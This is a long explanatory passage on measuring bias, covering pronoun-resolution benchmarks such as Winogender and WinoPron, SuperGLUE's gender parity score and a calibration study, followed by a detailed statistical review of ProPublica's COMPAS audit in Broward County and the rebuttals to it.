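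Gautam and colleagues take up the argument and recommend that researchers treat bias towards pronouns as distinct from bias towards social gender, and explicitly defend any inference from one to the other. In their own results, the two specialised coreference programs did well with "he" and "she" but were close to chance with singular "they" and far below it with "xe", which a comparison of only "he" and "she" would miss.

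The objection weakens the interpretation of Winogender more than its basic finding. Whatever the gender of an invented paramedic, the pronouns in "she knew it was too late" and "he knew it was too late" refer to the same person, so a program that gives different answers has made a mistake. That mistake would affect anyone whom a text calls "she". The assumption matters for the comparison with employment figures, which uses "she" to stand for the women whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted. Most people called "she" in news text are presumably women, so the approximation is tolerable for a rough correlation, but it fails for the people Cao and Daumé have in mind.

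### SuperGLUE and the gender parity score

Winogender reached a wider audience through SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks with a public ranking of models. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) added the sentences as a diagnostic, outside the main score. In the version it used, the model receives a sentence like "The electrician billed the customer because she had finished the job" and a statement that replaces the pronoun with one of the two people. The model then decides whether the statement follows from the sentence.

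They reported accuracy and a new figure, the gender parity score, which is the percentage of minimal pairs for which the model gives the same answer with either pronoun:

gender parity score = 100 × (pairs with the same answer ÷ all pairs)

The parity score is 100 minus the percentage of changed answers, which was the measure used in 2018. The neural program that changed 13% of its answers would have scored 87, although it was doing a different version of the task.

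| | Gender parity score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most frequent answer | 100.0 | 50.0% |
| BERT | 97.8 | 51.7% |
| BERT with extra training | 99.4 | 51.4% |
| People (estimate) | 99.3 | 99.7% |

BERT, a Google language model that was then among the strongest, has nearly the same parity score as the human readers, but its accuracy is barely above chance. Extra training on related tasks raised its parity score but not its accuracy. Wang and colleagues warn that a high parity score is meaningless without high accuracy, since a system that gives the same answer to everything scores 100 on parity, higher than people do.

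They also repeat Rudinger and colleagues' caution that a good result does not show an absence of bias, and note that their version leaves out the pronoun "they". They still thought the test worth including, to give a coarse indication of how social bias changes as models improve and to keep attention on the technology's social effects.

Developers of later commercial models have also published results on the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which asks questions about people instead of testing pronoun resolution. A typical question asks the model whether a girl or a boy is better at maths, with very little information about either. Google ran BBQ on PaLM 2, and Anthropic ran it on its Claude models and noted an improvement from Claude 1 to Claude 2, as Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) recount in *Bias in Language Models*.

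### Confidence in six open models

In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) used Winogender to find out whether a model's confidence in a pronoun matches human judgment. They tested six open-weight models with 6 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Their procedure differs from coreference resolution. For a sentence like "The paramedic helped the passenger because he was injured", they recorded the probability that the model gave to "he" and to "she" at the pronoun's position. A language model of this kind computes that probability from the preceding words alone, so it has not yet processed "was injured", which shows whom the pronoun refers to. They therefore measured which pronoun the model predicts after an opening about a paramedic and a passenger.

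"Accuracy" also has an unusual meaning here. Three people and an expert annotator labelled each pair according to whether the male or the female version was the more biased, and a model counts as accurate when its preferred pronoun matches the majority label. The main measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

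ECE = Σ (number in bin ÷ total) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

An error of zero is perfect. Sabir and colleagues also calculated the error separately for when the model preferred "he" and when it preferred "she". The results on Winogender were as follows.

| Model | Calibration error | When it prefers "he" | When it prefers "she" | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
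| GPT-J-6B | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.170 | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.099 | 0.076 | 0.200 | 70.7% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.112 | 0.079 | 0.273 | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-8B | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.141 | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.136 | 0.139 | 0.119 | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.373 | 0.372 | 0.421 | 57.3% |

Gemma-2's calibration error was nearly three times that of the next worst model. For five of the six models, confidence was less reliable when the model preferred "she". Small differences between models deserve little weight, because the calibration error for one model varied with a standard deviation of 0.015 when Sabir and colleagues drew repeated samples of 250 sentence pairs from WinoBias. That is more than the gap between GPT-J and Llama.

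A model can have a low error in this table and still be biased. A model that is 70% confident in the stereotypical pronoun every time, and agrees with the human labels 70% of the time, would have a calibration error of zero while sharing the stereotype. A model that gives "he" and "she" equal odds everywhere, and so matches the labels about half the time, would also have an error of about zero, but with no stereotype. Sabir and colleagues accept that calibration does not always correspond to human bias. They add that adjusting a model's confidence after training, which cut the error on WinoBias to about a third, does not remove the underlying bias.

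### Sentences that a model may have met before

The Winogender sentences have been in a public repository since 2018, and SuperGLUE distributes a copy. Training data drawn from web text collected since then may include them, possibly with the answers. Memorisation would be hard to detect from the scores because the set contains both members of every pair. A model that had memorised the answers would show high accuracy and near-perfect parity, as would an accurate model that treats the pronouns fairly.

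To keep WinoPron out of training data, Gautam and colleagues did not release it as plain text and avoided testing models behind commercial services that might keep the sentences. They still advise caution about results from any model trained on data from after August 2024. These precautions do not help with Winogender, the older set. The three largest Flan-T5 models scored 8 to 11 points lower on WinoPron than on Winogender, as one would expect if they had seen only the Winogender sentences in training. However, WinoPron's harder pronouns would also lower scores, and we cannot tell the two causes apart from this comparison.

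High scores may also come from word associations. Gautam and colleagues concede that these could be enough to solve many sentences in both sets, for example because "insurance" goes with "patient". They therefore consider their own accuracy figures generous and WinoPron unsuitable for testing reasoning.

### Short tests and realistic use

Even a sound set of sentences that a model has not seen before may be a poor guide to what happens when people use the model. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues found in a 2020 review that researchers used "bias" for many different things, often without explaining what harm they had in mind. Their 2021 paper, *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, described problems in the benchmarks themselves, including faulty logic, bad grammar and the confusion of race with culture and nationality.

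Winogender answers the first complaint better than many such tests, because Rudinger and colleagues defined what they were measuring, namely whether changing a pronoun changes the answer. Templates also have an advantage over natural text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* that templates give precise control but less variety, whereas text from the web is varied but may carry its own biases, which makes it hard to tell whether a bias comes from the model or the data.

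A controlled test does not provide evidence about harm in use. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in the fuller version of *Bias in Language Models*, tested whether a short test predicts longer, more realistic output. For the short test, they gave each model openings such as "accountant is", using 40 occupations from WinoBias, and compared the probabilities of male and female next words. For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, short profiles of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English. Each model wrote at least 30 texts per task and occupation, and the researchers classed each text as male or female by the majority of its pronouns.

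They scored the results in three ways. Neutrality is the average distance from an even split between male and female, skew is the overall lean towards male, and stereotype is the lean towards the gender more common in the job. The table shows how closely the short test and each realistic task agreed in ranking seven models from least to most biased. A value of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones.

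| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average rank correlation between the short test and the realistic tasks is 0.12. With only seven models, any single correlation could easily have come out differently, but the table gives no reason to choose a model based on the short test. The realistic tasks also agreed poorly with each other, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories could well write lopsided user profiles. When Lum and colleagues reworded the prompts for the three Llama-2 models, results on the short test still had little relation to results on the longer texts.

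"Accountant is" is not a Winogender sentence, but the 2024 version of the study came closer to Winogender. One of its short tests gave the models the WinoBias sentences and asked whom the pronoun referred to. The test measured bias as the average difference in the probability of the correct answer between cases where that answer fitted the stereotype and cases where it did not. The middle of the three sizes of Llama-2 was the least biased on these sentences, but not in any of the three writing tasks.

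Lum and colleagues recommend testing a model on its intended use, though they do not conclude that short benchmarks are useless. They describe their own tasks as only a step in that direction, since they never measured the effect on readers. The two kinds of test also require different abilities. In a Winogender sentence, the pronoun is already there and has one correct referent. A model writing a bedtime story chooses the character's gender itself, and no single choice is wrong, so a model could resolve every Winogender pronoun correctly and still make all the nurses in its stories women.

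## ProPublica's audit of COMPAS in Broward County

ProPublica's reporters worked from real cases instead of test sentences, so their results depend on how they matched records, what they counted as reoffending, and where they split COMPAS's ten-point scale in two.

### Why the reporters ran their own test

In 2016, there was little research on racial bias in risk scores. In a 2013 review of 19 risk tools used in the United States, Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh found only one or two American validity studies for most of them, often conducted by the tool's developers. Desmarais told ProPublica she could find no substantial set of studies on whether the scores were racially biased. In 2014, the US Attorney General, Eric Holder, asked the US Sentencing Commission to study the question, but it did not.

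Earlier studies of COMPAS had compared its accuracy across races and found little difference. Brennan and two colleagues put accuracy at 69% for white men and 67% for Black men in 2009, and researchers at Florida State University called it "equivalent" across races in Broward County in 2010. Neither group checked whether the tool wrongly rated one race as high risk more often. Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army had checked this in 2006 for a competing tool, using data on 532 men in a work-release programme. That tool wrongly classed 42.7% of the Black men as high risk, compared with 27.7% of the white men. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the account of methods that accompanied ProPublica's article, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) followed Whiteacre in drawing up a four-cell table for each group.

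ProPublica chose Broward because it is a large county that used COMPAS before trial, in a state with strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office began using the scores in 2008, hoping to release more low-risk defendants instead of building another jail. Staff scored nearly everyone soon after booking, except people accused of murder and other capital crimes, and judges received the scores at pretrial release hearings.

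### From 18,610 people to 7,214

Larson and colleagues built the data in four steps:

1. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, through a public records request to the sheriff's office. They discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial.
2. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, running to 1 April 2016, and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth.
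3. They added jail and prison records, to work out how long each person had been free to reoffend.
4. They took each person's race from the sheriff's own classification.

Matching records by name and birth date fails when a clerk mistypes either one. The reporters checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 15 (3.75%, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points). A wrong match can hide a person's new arrest or attach someone else's, but errors this rare could not alone have produced the gaps the reporters later found.

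The reporters also had to define reoffending. Northpointe's 2009 study had defined it as a fingerprintable arrest that led to a charge and a court filing. The reporters interpreted this as a criminal offence that led to a jail booking and happened after the crime for which the person was scored. They left out traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances, arrests for missing a court date, and later charges for earlier crimes. They included misdemeanours, so driving with an expired licence counted the same as a burglary. The two-year window came from Northpointe's guide, which describes the score as a prediction of a new misdemeanour or felony within two years.

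For the error tables, the reporters kept the 7,214 people who had a new arrest within two years or had spent at least two years outside custody. Other analyses needed different information and so used different numbers of people. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the way the reporters processed the published two-year files produced a biased sample.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
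| Everyone scored in 2013 and 2014 | 18,610 |
| Scored before trial | 11,757 |
| Survival analysis | 10,314 |
| Error tables, any new arrest | 7,214 |
| Error tables, violent crime | 6,454 |
| Regression, any new arrest | 6,172 |
| Regression, violent crime | 4,020 |

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes the data as a convenience sample, meaning that the reporters used the records they could obtain rather than a random sample of everyone COMPAS has scored. The data covers one county, two years and one stage of the legal process, with unusually few people from June and July 2013.

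### Counting the errors

The main result comes from two four-cell tables, shown here as one. "Higher risk" again means a score of 5 to 10.

| | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black defendants** | | | |
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| **White defendants** | | | |
| No new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| New arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

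Each rate is one cell divided by the total of its row or column.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 805 ÷ 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 ÷ 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 ÷ 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 ÷ 966 = 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 ÷ 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 ÷ 854 = 59.1% |
| Base rate | 1,901 ÷ 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 ÷ 2,454 = 39.4% |

The article gives the first figure as 44.9%, because the reporters rounded it twice.

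Among people who had no new arrest, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. If COMPAS had flagged these Black defendants at the white rate, 421 of them would have had the label instead of 805. Among people who did have a new arrest, white defendants were 1.7 times as likely as Black defendants to have a low-risk label, an error in the defendant's favour. The reporters round the 1.7 figure up to "almost twice as often" in their summary but give the exact figure in their detailed account.

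The predictive values differ much less than the false positive rates. With this many people, chance alone would typically move the gap in false positive rates by about 1.6 points, and the observed gap is 21. Chance would typically move the gap in predictive values by about 2 points, and the observed gap is 3.8, which is at the edge of statistical significance. This gap also runs in the opposite direction, since a higher-risk label was right slightly more often for Black defendants. Both results can hold at once because the two groups have different base rates.

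The reporters also compared how well the higher-risk label distinguished defendants who were arrested again from those who were not. Among white defendants, the label was 2.23 times as common in those with a new arrest as in those without one. For Black defendants, this ratio, called the positive likelihood ratio, was 1.61.

The article says COMPAS correctly predicted reoffending 61% of the time, but that figure is the predictive value, the share of defendants flagged as higher risk who had a new arrest (2,035 of 3,317). Counting low-risk predictions as well, 65.4% were right (63.8% for Black defendants and 67.0% for white defendants). The article also calls the tool "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip", but a predictive value should be compared with the share of all defendants who had a new arrest, which was 45%. Against that baseline, 61% is a modest improvement.

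The reporters published their data and code as ProPublica's *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*, so anyone can check these calculations. Elements of Data Science's *Predicting Crime*, a chapter of an online course, reproduces every cell. Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example for a software toolkit that tests fairness, uses the smaller group of 6,172 instead and shows the same pattern, with false positive rates of 42.3% for Black defendants and 22.0% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 28.5% and 49.6%, respectively.

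### Where to draw the line

The reporters divided the scores between 4 and 5, following Northpointe's guide, but Elements of Data Science calls that dividing line arbitrary. The line's effect depends on how the scores are spread. Among the 6,172 people in the regression sample, the numbers at each score were as follows.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
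| Black | 365 | 346 | 298 | 337 | 323 | 318 | 343 | 301 | 317 | 227 |
| White | 605 | 321 | 238 | 243 | 200 | 160 | 113 | 96 | 77 | 50 |

White defendants cluster at the bottom of the scale, with 29% of them at a score of 1, while Black defendants are spread almost evenly across all scores but the highest. As a result, any cutoff in the middle of the scale puts a larger share of Black defendants above it. These counts alone are not evidence of bias, because the two groups also had different rates of new arrest.

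The reporters repeated the test with a stricter line, counting only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk. The false positive rate fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were now about three times as likely as white defendants to be labeled high risk, up from twice, while the gap shrank from 21 percentage points to 11. Whether the stricter line made the disparity better or worse depends on whether a reader cares more about the number of people affected or the ratio. A stricter line also gives a lower label to more people who go on to reoffend, but the reporters gave no false negative rates for this version.

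### How 0.477 becomes "45 percent more likely"

Black and white defendants in Broward differed in age, past offences and current charges, any of which could explain a difference in scores. To allow for this, Larson and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several factors at once. The outcome was a score of 5 or more, and the factors were race, sex, age band, number of past offences, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and whether the person was arrested again within two years.

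The formula works with odds, the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite. Leaving out the terms for sex and for other races, it is:

ln(odds of a higher-risk label) = −1.526 + 0.477 (if Black) + 1.308 (if under 25) − 1.356 (if over 45) + 0.269 × (past offences) − 0.311 (if a misdemeanour) + 0.686 (if a new arrest)

Someone for whom all the added terms are zero belongs to the reference group. In this model that person is a white man aged 25 to 45, facing a felony charge, with no past offences and no new arrest. D-Lab's *Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)*, a rerun of the model by a data group at the University of California, Berkeley, spells out how the coefficient for Black defendants becomes a percentage:

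1. For the reference group, the odds are e^−1.526 = 0.217, a probability of 0.217 ÷ 1.217 = 17.9%.
2. The coefficient of 0.477 multiplies the odds by e^0.477 = 1.61.
3. Dividing 1.61 by (1 − 0.179 + 0.179 × 1.61) converts this odds ratio into a ratio of probabilities, or relative risk, of 1.45.

A Black man who matches the reference group in every other way therefore has a 25.9% chance of a higher-risk label, compared with 17.9% for a white man in the reference group. The article's claim that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score comes from the ratio of these two figures.

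The 45% applies only to the reference group. The model assumes the same odds ratio, 1.61, for everyone, but the relative risk changes with the starting probability, so the same coefficients give quite different figures for other men.

| | White | Black | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 to 45, felony, no past offences, no new arrest | 17.9% | 25.9% | 1.45 |
| Under 25, felony, three past offences, new arrest | 78.2% | 85.2% | 1.09 |
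| Over 45, misdemeanour, no past offences, no new arrest | 3.9% | 6.2% | 1.57 |

A young man with a record already has a high chance of the label, so race can add little to it in relative terms. The article presents the 45% as a general fact about Black defendants, and readers had no way to know that it described only men in the reference group. The 95% interval for the coefficient, 0.341 to 0.613, corresponds to a 31% to 60% higher chance of the label for that group. The reporters converted the coefficient for women in the same way and read it as a sign that COMPAS overrates their risk.

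The article's claim that the regression "isolated the effect of race" is too strong. The regression includes a person's later arrests, which COMPAS could not have known, so it compares people who behaved alike afterwards. In that respect it repeats the error-rate comparison with more controls, and it cannot show that the software uses race or a substitute for it.

The controls are also crude. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) object mainly to the three age bands. They estimate that the raw COMPAS score falls steeply with age, so that a 25-year-old scores almost 0.9 points above a 45-year-old with an otherwise identical record. The regression puts both in the same band. Because race and age are correlated in the Broward data, some of the effect of age could show up as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues reproduced the large race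 coefficient, but found that adding race to models that already allowed properly for age barely improved their predictions. Their account of the formula is a reconstruction that they cannot verify. The objection considerably weakens the 45% figure but does not affect the four-cell tables, which make no assumption about age.

### Following defendants over time

The error tables treat an arrest in the first week and one in the twenty-third month alike. They also leave out people whom the records did not cover for long enough. Larson and colleagues therefore ran a Cox proportional hazards model, the method Northpointe had used in its own study. At each point in time, the model compares people who are still free and have no new arrest, and estimates how much faster one group is being arrested than another. The analysis followed each person from the day of the score until a new offence or 1 April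 2016, excluding time in custody.

People in the high band were rearrested at 3.5 times the rate of those in the low band. Northpointe's study had found a ratio of 5.6. The reporters accepted that both results show the score has predictive value.

The reporters then calculated concordance, the share of pairs in which the person who reoffended had the higher risk rating. Guessing would give 50%. COMPAS reached 63.6% using the three risk bands and 66.4% using the full ten-point scale, below the 70% that Northpointe's paper cites as a rule of thumb for satisfactory accuracy. Concordance was almost identical for white defendants (62.5%) and Black defendants (62.3%), which agrees with the earlier studies.

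A second version of the model allowed the effect of a score to differ by race. White defendants in the high band had new arrests at 3.61 times the rate of white defendants in the low band, while for Black defendants the ratio was 2.99. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057), so it is thin evidence for the reporters' conclusion that the score performs differently by race.

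Most of that difference is at the bottom of the scale. Black defendants were arrested again at about 1.3 times the white rate in the low band and about 1.1 times in the high band. The four-cell tables likewise show new arrests among 35% of low-risk Black defendants and 29% of low-risk white defendants. So COMPAS did not simply inflate the scores of Black defendants. Among people with the same label, Black defendants were, if anything, arrested more often than the label implied, even though they had harsher labels than white defendants with the same outcome.

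### Violent crime

The reporters repeated the analysis for the COMPAS violence score, using the FBI's definition of violent crime (murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault).

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, no violent offence | 1,692 | 1,679 |
| Higher risk, no violent offence | 1,043 | 380 |
| Low risk, violent offence | 170 | 129 |
| Higher risk, violent offence | 273 | 77 |
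| False positive rate | 38.1% | 18.5% |
| False negative rate | 38.4% | 62.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.7% | 16.8% |

The false positive rate was again about twice as high for Black defendants. Concordance was 65.1%, and this time the survival model showed no significant difference by race in what a high score meant.

The regression for the violence score gave a race coefficient of 0.659, which the same three steps convert to "77 percent more likely." The reference group has a 9.6% chance of a higher-risk label, and a Black man who otherwise matches that group has a 17.0% chance. The criticism of the age bands is stronger here, since being under 25 made a higher violence score 6.4 times as likely, compared with 2.5 times for the general score.

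The article calls the violence score "remarkably unreliable" because only 20% of the defendants it flagged went on to commit a violent crime within two years. Among all defendants, 11.4% did, so the flagged group offended at 1.7 times the average rate. The score is therefore useful for ranking people, but it is a poor basis for locking up any one of them because most of those flagged had no violent offence. Predicting no violence for every defendant would have been right 88.6% of the time, against 69.9% for COMPAS.

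### "Machine Bias" and its paired cases

ProPublica published *Machine Bias* on 23 May 2016. Its subheading described software used to predict future criminals and added, "And it's biased against blacks." The article opens with two arrests. In 2014 Brisha Borden, who is Black and was then 18, and a friend picked up a child's unlocked bicycle and scooter, worth $80 in total, tried to ride them, and dropped them when a woman ran after them. The summer before, Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. Prater had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, while Borden's record consisted of juvenile misdemeanours.

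COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics. Three more pairs of defendants in the article follow the same pattern.

| Arrest | Lower score | Later offences | Higher score | Later offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petty theft | 3 (Prater) | Grand theft | 8 (Borden) | None |
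| Drug possession | 3 | Three drug possessions | 10 | None |
| Drink-driving | 1 | Domestic violence battery | 6 | None |
| Shoplifting | 3 | Grand theft | 6 | None |

These pairs made a statistical finding easier to grasp by connecting it to people such as Borden, a teenager who spent two nights in jail. But each pair joins one false positive to one false negative, and the reporters could have found pairs that point the other way. Their tables include 532 Black defendants with a low-risk label and a new arrest, and 349 white defendants with a higher-risk label and no new arrest. The evidence for a racial difference is that one kind of mistake was more common than the other, which no single pair can show.

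One outcome also doesn't prove a score wrong. Roughly four in ten people COMPAS flagged had no new arrest, so a tool working as well as its maker intended would produce many cases like Borden's. She and Prater also differed in age and sex as well as race. In the reporters' regression, being under 25 raised the chance of a higher score far more than being Black did, so age may account for much of the gap between Borden's 8 and Prater's 3.

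### What the reporters could not observe

ProPublica's reporters did not need Northpointe's help to do the audit. They found the gap in false positive rates, their central finding, by counting wrong labels, which did not require a theory of how COMPAS works. They could not find out why Black defendants received more of these wrong labels.

On the Sunday before publication, Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its formula, including that it uses education and employment, but withheld the calculation. According to the company's documentation, as Rudin and colleagues describe it, the general score adds up a person's age, age at first arrest and three subscales. Public records supply all four items of the subscale on criminal involvement, but none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. The difference in labels could come from any of these subscales or from age,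 and the remedy would depend on which. If the questions about work are responsible, a county could ask for a version without them. If past arrests are responsible, the dispute is as much about policing as about the software.

Without access to the calculation, people outside the company also cannot tell whether a surprising score comes from a bad formula or a data entry error. Rudin and colleagues found a man in the Broward records with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, whose violence score was 1. Someone may have entered his history wrongly, or the formula may give it little weight.

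The audit also did not measure whether anyone spent longer in jail because of a score. The reporters found a weak link between higher scores and longer stays before trial. The correlation is 0.21 in the rerun by Responsibly, so scores account for about 4% of the variation in length of stay. The reporters warned that judges might not have caused the link, since people with high scores may be poorer and less able to pay bond. John Hurley, the judge who oversaw most of the county's release hearings, told them that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. He had raised Borden's bond from a recommended $0 to $1,000, but he could not remember the case or whether her score had influenced his decision.

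The article's best evidence that a score changed a decision comes from a sentencing in Wisconsin. Paul Zilly had agreed to a plea deal for stealing a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. After seeing Zilly's COMPAS scores, the judge rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison. Brennan testified on appeal that he had not designed the software for sentencing, and the judge then cut the term to 18 months, saying he would probably have given that sentence without COMPAS. Broward officials told the reporters that their county did not use the scores in sentencing.

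To measure the score's effect on judges, researchers need cases that differ only in whether the judge had it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that used a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge received the assessment. A difference between decisions made with and without the assessment can therefore be attributed to the tool.

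In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues later compared more than ten thousand Broward court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. They studied whether people were sentenced to confinement, although county officials had denied using COMPAS in sentencing. The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial, which Broward did not run, because other things may have changed over the same years. They found that people with low scores were much less likely to be confined than similar people had been before COMPAS, and people with high scores were much more likely. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened because Black defendants received higher scores.

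## Rebuttals and re-analyses of the Broward data

Because ProPublica released its data and code, its critics could work from the same records. They mostly accepted the reporters' counts but disagreed with them about which ones mattered. Three years later, an economist found a mistake in the files both sides had used.

### Northpointe's reply

In July 2016 Northpointe published a 37-page reply by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. They argued that a fair tool should rank defendants equally well in each racial group, which they called accuracy equity, and should have predictive parity. The company dismissed ProPublica's error rates as being of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency".

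ProPublica's own counts give these figures for how often each label was wrong, which is what Northpointe wanted to compare.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, but no new arrest | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| Low risk, but a new arrest | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| Higher risk of violence, but no violent offence | 79.3% | 83.2% |
| Low risk of violence, but a violent offence | 9.1% | 7.1% |

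By this measure, the labels were, if anything, too lenient towards Black defendants. The gap in the second row is nearly four times what chance would typically produce, so a low-risk label meant something slightly different for each group.

Northpointe also accused ProPublica of ignoring base rates. A larger share of Black defendants had new arrests, so a tool that ranks people well will place a larger share of them above any cutoff, including more who are not arrested again. The company called the unequal false positive rates a natural result of applying an unbiased score to groups whose scores are distributed differently. Researchers soon proved that when base rates differ, an imperfect tool's high-risk labels cannot be correct equally often for both groups if its false positive and false negative rates are also equal.

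ProPublica answered that this was true but incomplete. COMPAS labeled 59% of Black defendants higher risk, although 51% of all Black defendants were arrested again. For white defendants, the figures were 35% and 39%. The tool therefore flagged too many Black defendants and too few white defendants. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told the reporters that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's.

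The same reply mixes up the two denominators. It gives 45% as the share of Black higher-risk defendants whom COMPAS misclassified, but 45% is the share of Black defendants without a new arrest who were labeled higher-risk. Of the Black defendants labeled higher-risk, 37% had no new arrest.

A separate, point-by-point answer, ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, makes a more serious mistake. To show that base rates did not explain the result, the reporters cited their likelihood ratios, 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. They concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Their own table contradicts this, because a likelihood ratio has to be combined with the base rate:

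odds of a new arrest, given the label = odds in the whole group × likelihood ratio

For Black defendants, multiplying the starting odds of 1.06 by the label's likelihood ratio of 1.61 gives odds of about 1.70, or a probability of 63%. For white defendants, 0.65 × 2.23 gives about 1.45, or 59%. The label raised the odds by a larger factor for white defendants, but they started from lower odds and ended slightly lower.

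ProPublica had a stronger case on the choice of cutoff. Northpointe objected that combining the medium and high bands inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica replied that the disparity was starker when it counted only the high band. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had not allowed for different norm groups, which could shift the line between low and medium. But ProPublica had used the labels that the county's defendants actually received, which a judge would have seen.

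Northpointe pointed out that COMPAS looked most accurate in the smaller sample of people with complete records. ProPublica conceded this but defended the larger sample, which it had used for the survival analysis. It also admitted that 4 of 10,985 defendants in one analysis had overlapping time periods, but this did not change the results.

ProPublica objected in turn to Northpointe's ROC curves. An ROC curve plots the share of reoffenders a tool flags against the share of non-reoffenders it flags, at every possible cutoff. COMPAS scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, but Northpointe had smoothed its curves, and ProPublica said the smoothing hid differences between Black and white defendants at particular scores.

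### Whether a score means the same for both races

Two months after Northpointe's reply, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published an academic rebuttal of the audit, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. It took its definition of bias from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the professional guidelines for exams. Under those guidelines, an exam is biased if the same score predicts different results for different groups. A lower average score for one group is not enough on its own to show bias. Flores and colleagues accused ProPublica of treating a difference in average scores as bias and of not knowing that the standards existed.

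Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp kept the 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's regression sample. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which resembles concordance but ignores when each arrest happened. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. COMPAS reached 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

To test whether a score means the same for both races, they fitted logistic regressions that predict a new arrest:

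ln(odds of a new arrest) = *a* + *b* × age + *c* (if female) + *d* × score + *e* (if Black) + *f* × score (if Black)

If *e* is not zero, Black and white defendants with the same score have different odds of a new arrest. If *f* is not zero, an extra point on the scale changes those odds more for one race than for the other. The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The last three rows come from models that include the score.

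| | Any new arrest | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Black, score left out of the model | 1.45 | 1.57 |
| Each extra point of score | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Black, score included | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Each extra point, Black compared with white | 0.99 | 1.01 |

In a model without the COMPAS score, a Black defendant's odds of a new arrest were 45% higher than those of a white defendant of the same age and sex. When the score was added, the difference fell to 9% and was not statistically significant. Flores and colleagues concluded that a given score means roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for either race.

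The evidence supports the rebuttal for any new arrest but is less clear for violent arrests. The rebuttal treats the odds ratio of 1.24 in the violence model as insignificant, but adding race improved that model's fit enough to pass the usual 5% test (a chi-square change of 5.15, p = 0.02). The improvement does not meet the much stricter 0.1% threshold that the rebuttal recommends for samples of 10,000. If the difference is real, Black defendants had more violent arrests than white defendants with the same score, which is the opposite of the bias ProPublica alleged.

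The models also control for age and sex, an adjustment a judge reading a score does not make. In the raw figures, 73% of white and 75% of Black defendants in the high band were arrested again. In the medium band, the rates were 53% and 56%. The gap was wider in the low band, as in ProPublica's own counts.

Flores and colleagues, like Northpointe, objected to combining the three risk bands into two. They said the proper practice is to test both possible cutoffs, and they did so.

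| | False positives, Black | False positives, white | False negatives, Black | False negatives, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and high count as risky | 42% | 22% | 28% | 50% |
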